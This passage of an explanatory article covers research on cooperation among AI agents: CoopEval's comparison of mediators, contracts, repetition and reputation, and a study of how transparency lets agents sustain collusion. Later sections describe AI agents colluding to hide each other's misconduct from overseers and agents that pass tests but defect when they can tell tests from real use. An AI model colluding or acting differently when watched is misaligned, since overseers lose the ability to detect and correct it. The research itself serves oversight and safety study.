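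Nobody can disclose a false strategy in this game, because the model acts on the same text that the others read. Outside the game, an owner could display one strategy and run another. The other parties would then have to investigate the agent, which might behave well only while it was being tested.

### Other ways to make cooperation pay

Agents without readable strategies can use other arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these arrangements using six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points. In single games without any of these arrangements, all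 but the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

One arrangement is a mediator, a third party that acts for anyone who delegates to it and follows a rule that everyone can read. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. The mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. If Ben delegates, Ana earns 2 by delegating but only 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects for Ben. If Ben doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for Ana, so she earns the same as if she had defected. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting. Players also don't have to submit identical code.

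A contract changes the payoffs by adding enforceable payments. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points. A lone defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. If both defect, the payments cancel. Each player now earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

With repetition, the same players meet again, here with an 80% chance of another round. With reputation, players change partners every round but see what each new partner has done recently. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

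The table shows average results for all four games, on a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common.

| | Equal mix of models | After more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No arrangement** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, full history** | 0.23 | not calculated |
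| **Reputation, partner's history only** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, any of the four arrangements can make full cooperation stable, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts and mediators were easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives, and a mediator leaves each agent to decide only whether to delegate. Reputation requires an agent to work out what a partner's history implies. Models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history.

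The arrangements might rank differently if they were designed differently. The agents proposed and voted on their own mediators and contracts, but had no way to agree on how to judge reputations. Contracts also benefited some models more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues have not yet tested readable programs, so their results can't show whether reading a counterpart's strategy works as well as a contract.

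### The cost to outsiders

Cooperation that benefits the players can harm everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers who commit to matching their competitors' prices. Suppose Ana's and Ben's shops both charge $100 and promise to match any lower price. If Ana cuts her price to $90, Ben's falls too, so she wins none of his customers and earns $10 less on each sale. Both shops therefore keep charging $100, and their customers pay more than they would if the shops competed on price.

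AI agents could collude in a similar way when developers rely on them to check each other. Suppose each of two agents gains by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means hiding misconduct from the people in charge. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines how much agents need to know about each other to sustain such collusion.

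In their model, a program receives a probability for each program its opponent might be, rather than the opponent's code. A program with a caution level of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would knowingly cooperate with. Transparency ranges from 0, where a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, where it is told exactly which program it faces. The researchers calculated which outcomes were stable for a set of eight programs and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread.

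In this model, a slight increase in transparency can move agents from mutual defection to full cooperation. When the information concerned the opponent's behavior and the caution level was 0.8, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for full cooperation. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at complete transparency.

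The exact threshold is less certain than the general pattern. The researchers used Lean, a proof-checking system, to verify how the programs act against each other, but the outcomes of a few pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, for which they assumed one answer. Under the other answer, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The eight programs are also far simpler than language models.

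Information helps agents collude only if it reflects what they will do. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for agents that don't choose at random, if both can change their actions without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes are the same as with no transparency. For example, an agent might see only how its counterpart behaves on a set of tests. If the counterpart can tell the tests from the real interaction, it can pass them and still defect. This possibility also limits what honest agents can gain from testing each other.

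Developers could restrict what agents learn about one another without giving up human oversight. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note that regulators and security teams can inspect strategies written as code, and they can do so without letting the agents read each other's code.
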